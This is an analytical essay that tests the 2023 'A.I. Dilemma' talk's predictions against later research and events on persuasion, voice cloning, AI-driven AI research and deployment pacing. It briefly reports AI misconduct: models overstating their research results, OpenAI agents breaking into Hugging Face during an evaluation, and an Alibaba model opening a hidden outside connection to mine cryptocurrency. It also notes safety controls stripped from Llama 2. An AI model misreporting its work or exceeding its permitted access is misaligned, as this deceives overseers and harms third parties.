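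Later models answer chemistry questions well. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 2,700 questions, and the best models outscored the best human chemists in the study on average, though they still failed some basic tasks. But in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). That result may not hold for today's stronger models. Still, Harris had no good evidence for the nerve gas claim when he made it.

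### "AI makes stronger AI"

Raskin argued that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can make better versions of itself. His evidence was that models could generate some of their own training data and make computer code run faster. In the code study (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model made about a quarter of the programs it worked on more than 2.5 times faster. Raskin acknowledged that nobody had yet fully applied this to AI systems themselves.

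He also guessed that OpenAI had built Whisper, its transcription system, to turn videos and podcasts into training text. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper on more than a million hours of YouTube videos and trained GPT-4 on the transcripts.

AI now does a substantial share of AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

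Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the important idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. So AI does make stronger AI, but people still direct much of the work.

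Raskin's stronger claim was that this feedback would produce a "double exponential", in which the doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying constant as it does in an ordinary exponential. The evaluation group METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024. That speedup is consistent with a double exponential, but also with a single shift to a steeper ordinary exponential.

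The evidence better supports his claim that experts underestimate progress. In a 2021 contest, forecasters predicted that AI would score 52 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2025, and a Google model reached 50 per cent in mid-2022. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were also too cautious. They gave only six of 39 tasks less than an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years, and one of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI solved one in less than three years. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours.

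Raskin overcorrected, however, by predicting that AI would probably solve all of the competition problems by the end of 2023. The best published score at that point was about 84 per cent.

### Persuasion and "the last human election"

AlphaPersuade was Raskin's name for a system that nobody had built. He took the idea from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Two AIs would each receive a secret topic and try to get the other to say positive things about it. After enough rounds, he said, the system would be "better than any known human at persuasion".

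The analogy with Go is incomplete. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games without human help. Two AIs that practise persuasion on each other may learn only how to persuade AIs, and developers would need human reactions to find out whether the skill works on people.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers trained a second model on people's reactions in earlier conversations to predict which of several replies would persuade a person most, and the chatbot sent that reply. Training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models less accurate.

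Raskin's prediction about AI's ability to persuade has since come true, though not in the way he described. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

He predicted that "2024 will be the last human election", meaning that in later ones people would be figureheads and the side with more computing power would win. He was more cautious in his essay with Harari and colleagues, which said that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans".

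Several groups looked for AI's influence on elections in 2024 and found little. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the US result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Strictly speaking, these findings don't refute Raskin, who had called 2024 a human election. The first US presidential election that can test his claim is in 2028.

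The mechanism he proposed can be tested sooner. He imagined bots that would persuade voters by building relationships with them over six years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried a short version with 3,160 people, whose chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. They report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

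Eight weeks is much shorter than six years, and a companion that a user loves might have more influence than an ordinary assistant. Still, the slow, hidden persuasion that worried Raskin looks much weaker than open argument. In politics, though, open argument can only reach voters who agree to the conversation. Computing power may also matter less than he thought. In the 2025 experiments, training for persuasion made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models, so a campaign with little computing power could still compete.

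### Voices and faces as proof of identity

"This is the year that all content-based verification breaks," Raskin said in 2023. He meant that people would no longer be able to verify someone's identity by seeing or hearing them. Microsoft researchers had shown in January that a system could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Raskin imagined a scammer who phones a child, records a few words, and then calls the parents in the child's voice to ask for a Social Security number.

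The threat was already real in February 2023, when the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the chief financial officer and other colleagues. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners took a clone for the real person about 80 per cent of the time.

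Institutions have been slow to respond, as Raskin expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, although AI had "fully defeated" it. Altman also co-founded a company that sells a way to prove that someone is human. Losses from voice-cloning scams are hard to estimate. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, but the Federal Trade Commission's total does not separate scams that used cloned voices from those that did not, and victims often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned.

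Raskin was right that a voice or a face is no longer good evidence of identity on its own, but he exaggerated how quickly and completely identity checks would fail. A bank can ask for a code or call back on a known number, and a family can agree on a password.

### The charge of panic-mongering

Critics began accusing the speakers of spreading panic before the video was public. Steven Levy of Wired saw a version of the talk in New York and responded in March 2023 with *How to Start an AI Panic*. He agreed that companies should release AI thoughtfully, but wrote that it is hard to think clearly when someone presents AI as the apocalypse. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt accused Harris of "Panic-as-a-Business", a career built on frightening people. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she accused the newer documentary of giving baseless claims the same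 weight as expert opinion.

Levy's criticism is better because it does not depend on guessing at motives. Weiss-Blatt gives no figures for what Harris earned from the campaign, and he could be sincere but mistaken. The speakers also spent several minutes on cloned voices and on AI that finds and exploits security flaws, although Weiss-Blatt says the talk distracted people from real problems such as deepfakes and cybersecurity.

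But she is right about the presentation. The speakers drew AI as a monster, predicted "reality collapse", and told the audience that doubts after the talk would feel like "the rest of the world is gaslighting you". That last remark is particularly unhelpful because it gives listeners a reason to distrust anyone who disagrees. The speakers should also have added caveats to the nerve gas claim and the children's ages. When the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the extinction survey, he replied, "Don't trust one survey," according to The Daily Beast. He was still relying on that survey in the New York Times essay.

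The extinction figure is also difficult to reconcile with the speakers' statement that they had not come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse". They could reasonably have cited it to show that people in the field were worried, but Harris also said that companies were loading humanity onto the plane by releasing their products. The survey had asked about losing control of advanced future systems, which could happen in a company's own laboratory before the public had used them. If the figure justifies slowing anything, it justifies slowing the research and training that Harris said he did not want to stop.

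## The call to slow public deployment

Harris told the 2023 audience that he and Raskin had asked AI safety experts, in dozens of phone calls, what would help most. The answer, he said, was to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models while research continued. In The Singju Post transcript, he also says that companies should have to show a system is safe before they release it, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, so that citizens don't have to prove it dangerous. He adds that the companies would have to negotiate a slowdown together because none of them can stop the race alone. He compared releasing AI to the public with testing nuclear weapons above ground.

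Raskin added two measures that others had suggested to him. "Know your customer" checks, a term from banking, would require a company to find out who is getting its model. Liability would make the company pay if the model leaked and someone did damage with it, as a parent pays when a child breaks something in a supermarket. His example was LLaMA, a model that Meta had offered to researchers 13 days earlier. Applicants only had to fill in a form, and within days someone had leaked the model to the message board 4chan.

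Checks are of little use after a leak, because nobody can recall the copies. Liability works before a leak by giving a company a reason to guard its model better or share it less. But a developer that had to pay for every misuse would probably never let people download a model, and Raskin did not say whether a company that had taken reasonable care should still pay.

The speakers also left open which systems to slow down, for how long, and who would decide whether a system was safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, addressed some of these questions in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he wants independent testers to examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research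 that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release. This is close to what Harris asked for but much narrower, since a chatbot that encouraged a lonely teenager to depend on it could pass all four tests.

### The pause letter

The talk's proposal differs from the one in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the Future of Life Institute published 13 days later, though people often confuse the two. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It would have let a company keep adding GPT-4 to products for children, whereas Harris's proposal would have let the company train a far more powerful model as long as it kept the model in-house.

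Raskin signed the letter, and a list of signatories on OODA Loop gives his name with both of his organisations. His signature shows that he was willing to go further than the talk did, although wanting to slow training is compatible with wanting to slow release. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause.

### Objections to slowing down

Steven Levy, the Wired writer who accused the speakers of starting a panic, doubted that any company would hold back while its rivals went ahead, or that China would. The speakers start from the same premise about companies. It is a good objection to relying on voluntary restraint, but a weaker one to a law or a joint agreement. A page from Fudan University describes a pause by joint agreement, in which laboratories in several countries would all stop under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped.

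The same issue came up in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recorded critics' objection that the industry could stop the work itself. That criticism is only partly fair because, as in the two-company game, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone.

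Delay also has a downside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Raskin replies that the benefits of AI will count for little if society collapses. That is true of a large enough catastrophe, but it doesn't help anyone decide how long to wait.

As a rough calculation, suppose a year's delay forgoes benefits worth *B*, a catastrophe would do harm *L*, and the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by *p*. The delay is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. If a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing 100 years of benefits, the delay has to lower its probability by more than one percentage point. If the harm equals only five years of benefits, the delay has to lower the probability by more than 20 points. Harris's proposal would keep *B* fairly small, since medical researchers could go on using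 AI, but it would reduce only the dangers that come from public release.

Other critics thought that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from harm that was already happening. The pause letter's first reference is a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who responded that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power. "The A.I. Dilemma" is open to a similar complaint, because Harris told the audience that he was not talking about "AI bias and fairness" or the automation of jobs.

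The two sets of concerns can support the same remedies, such as liability. After a Senate forum in December 2023, Okezue Bell of the advocacy group Fidutam said that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into much larger threats (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). But lawmakers have limited time, and rules written for one kind of harm may not address another.

### China

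Harris and Raskin gave four reasons in 2023 why slower public release would not mean losing to China. Unregulated AI would weaken the United States from within, as they thought social media had. The Chinese government did not trust the models enough to let its own public use them. Chinese developers followed American work closely and gained most from open models such as LLaMA, so fewer American releases would slow them too. US export controls were also already restricting China's progress. They concluded that the United States could slow public release, do research as fast as it liked and still keep its lead.

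The second reason was soon out of date. The Chinese company Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot a week after the talk and opened it to the public that August. The third has also weakened, because China now produces some of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Amazon pitched Ergo, an open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026, as an American alternative to the Chinese ones, and that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Chinese developers can still learn from American releases, but they no longer depend on a leak from Meta.

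Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts a version of the first reason but draws the opposite conclusion. He told Raskin in Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path* that China is well adapted to a world with many powerful open models because it controls its information networks. He wants the United States and its allies to do whatever it takes to stay ahead, and then to export AI with built-in protections for privacy and civil liberties.

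In his 2026 interview with Masters of Scale, Raskin described the competition differently. He said that China is deploying AI to strengthen its society rather than trying to build the single most advanced AI, while the United States pursues maximum power as fast as possible. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggested on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the race may depend more on which country puts AI to work across its economy than on who builds the smartest model first.

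This view creates a problem for the 2023 proposal. If the contest with China is over deployment, slowing deployment means slowing down in that contest. Raskin could answer that what matters is how well a country deploys AI, and that a chatbot designed to maximise engagement does nothing for national strength. That argument supports choosing carefully what to release more than it supports slowing release in general.

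### Restraint in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic came close to trying the 2023 proposal. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with greatly improved hacking skills, to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Raskin thought Anthropic had done "a reasonable job", even though it was still racing. He objected that it had given access to 40 private companies while governments, including those in Europe, had none, and he asked whether a world where eight private companies had developed nuclear weapons would sound safe.

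Raskin also called the model's hacking "better than state-level". Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), was more cautious. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

The restriction gave defenders about two months. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The technology writer Michael Parekh reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A government can evidently slow public deployment at short notice, without agreement among the companies.

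Slower release would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in, when OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Raskin gives a similar example. He says an AI that Alibaba was still training opened a hidden connection to the outside world and began mining cryptocurrency. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* blames the July incident on a chain of poor human decisions, but even by that account, the danger arose inside a company.

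Harris's comparison with nuclear testing is more apt than he may have intended. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground, but they moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons. An AI company that cannot sell its best model can likewise keep using it to build the next one.

By September 2026 the debate had shifted towards slowing development itself. Amodei called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Parekh reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions to slow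 down.

Anthropic took some steps alone in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Of these measures, the pause was the closest to what Harris had asked for in 2023.

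These delays may achieve very little. In the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and other companies' work continue in the meantime.

The waiting period does somewhat better in the same group's model, because it applies again with each new system. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about four months. During each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one model of how AI speeds up its own development, so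 they are better as a guide to scale than as predictions.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is little evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

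A joint slowdown faces a legal obstacle that Harris and Raskin did not mention in 2023. On 18 September 2026, less than a week after the companies' leaders endorsed pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers regard this public support as an unlawful agreement among competitors. This is only an allegation, and public statements are very different from a signed deal. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so the negotiated slowdown that Harris wanted would be much safer legally with the government's approval. Amodei had already asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

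### What Raskin wants now

Raskin's later proposals go beyond the release of AI to international agreements on it. In his earlier Masters of Scale interview he said that if AI goes well, the United States and China will at some point have agreed on "smart red lines". When el Kaliouby doubted that the world was on that path, he replied, "Oh, we are not on that path." He now expects self-interest to bring the two countries together, once their leaders understand that neither can control what it is building. He suggests shutting delegates from 100 countries in a hotel for six weeks until they reach an agreement, and says that nobody has seriously tried.

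He also sees two ways for AI to go badly even without a race. If everyone has powerful AI, anyone can attack a hospital's computers or design a disease. If only a few companies or governments have it, they gain enormous wealth and power and can watch everyone else. Hammond illustrates the choice by imagining that X-ray glasses suddenly appear. People could get used to having no privacy, protect themselves with lead-lined clothes and copper-wired walls, or let the government confiscate the glasses and have sole use of them.

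Raskin wants a "narrow path" between the two, where anyone with power has a matching responsibility. This is more an aim than a policy, and it complicates his earlier proposal, because restricting access to a dangerous model also concentrates power. He is also inconsistent about how much choice remains. He objects to the word "inevitable", but used it himself when he told Hammond that AI would bring total surveillance.

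Raskin's main economic worry is an "intelligence curse", analogous to the resource curse. Governments that earn most of their money from oil have less reason to invest in their people, as he says happened in Venezuela and South Sudan. If AI did most of the productive work, he argues, governments everywhere could come to treat education and welfare as charity. But some countries avoid the resource curse. Norway found oil and still invests heavily in its people, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions.

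Raskin's remedies include employment insurance, heavier taxes on capital than on labour, and taxes on GPUs (the chips that run AI) and tokens (the pieces of text that models process). He also wants every person to own part of AI companies, which he calls "universal basic ownership". He gives no tax rates and does not say how the public would acquire its shares. Shared ownership could work against a slowdown, since citizens who received dividends from AI companies would have a financial reason to want them to grow quickly.

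### Models for an agreement

The history of *The Day After* is less encouraging than Raskin suggests. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed", but he also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany days after the broadcast in November 1983. Soviet television did not show the film until 1987, so it could not have created common knowledge between the two peoples before their leaders met at Reykjavik in 1986.

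The film could have contributed more to the treaty of December 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles. The treaty covered large objects that inspectors could count. Harris acknowledged in the talk that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, comparing it to calculus, which is available to everyone. He overstated the difficulty, at least for the most advanced systems, because training them requires huge numbers of specialised chips.

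Raskin's newer model, the spread of social media bans for children from Australia to other countries, fits some parts of the AI problem better than others. Australia could act first because a country loses very little by keeping its children off Instagram, whatever its neighbours do. A government could restrict AI companions for children in the same way, but one that limits its most powerful AI has to worry that a rival will pull ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

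### Washington and the courts

Raskin probably attended the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting that Senator Chuck Schumer held on 13 September 2023. Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) describes him and Harris as invited speakers and advertises their account of what they told the meeting. Miller lists both among the attendees who later discussed it publicly, and Raskin remembers sitting across the table from the companies' leaders. However, a list of expected guests from ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) names Harris but not Raskin.

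More than 65 senators came. Schumer said that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether the government should regulate AI, but the companies made no commitments at the meeting. The Washington Post reported that Harris told the room his team had removed the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model for $800 and obtained instructions for making biological weapons. Mark Zuckerberg answered that people could find such information online. Raskin had raised the same problem with the LLaMA leak, and the senators left it unresolved.

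The Center for Humane Technology's most concrete policy work has been on liability. In 2024 it published a framework for holding AI developers responsible under rules like those for other products. It also assisted in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, in which the judge ruled in 2025 that she could pursue product liability claims over the app's design. The ruling moved the law in the direction the Center wanted, but it is unclear from the ruling how much the Center's help mattered. The ruling concerned harm to a user and did not address Raskin's 2023 idea of making developers pay when strangers misuse a leaked model.

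The Center's influence on legislation is harder to find. It has published an AI Roadmap with seven principles, which it promotes on the page for *The AI Doc*, and it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) along with trade unions, religious groups and the Future of Life Institute. In 2025 Raskin criticised a proposal in Congress to stop states from making their own AI rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. So many others opposed it that the Center can claim little credit.
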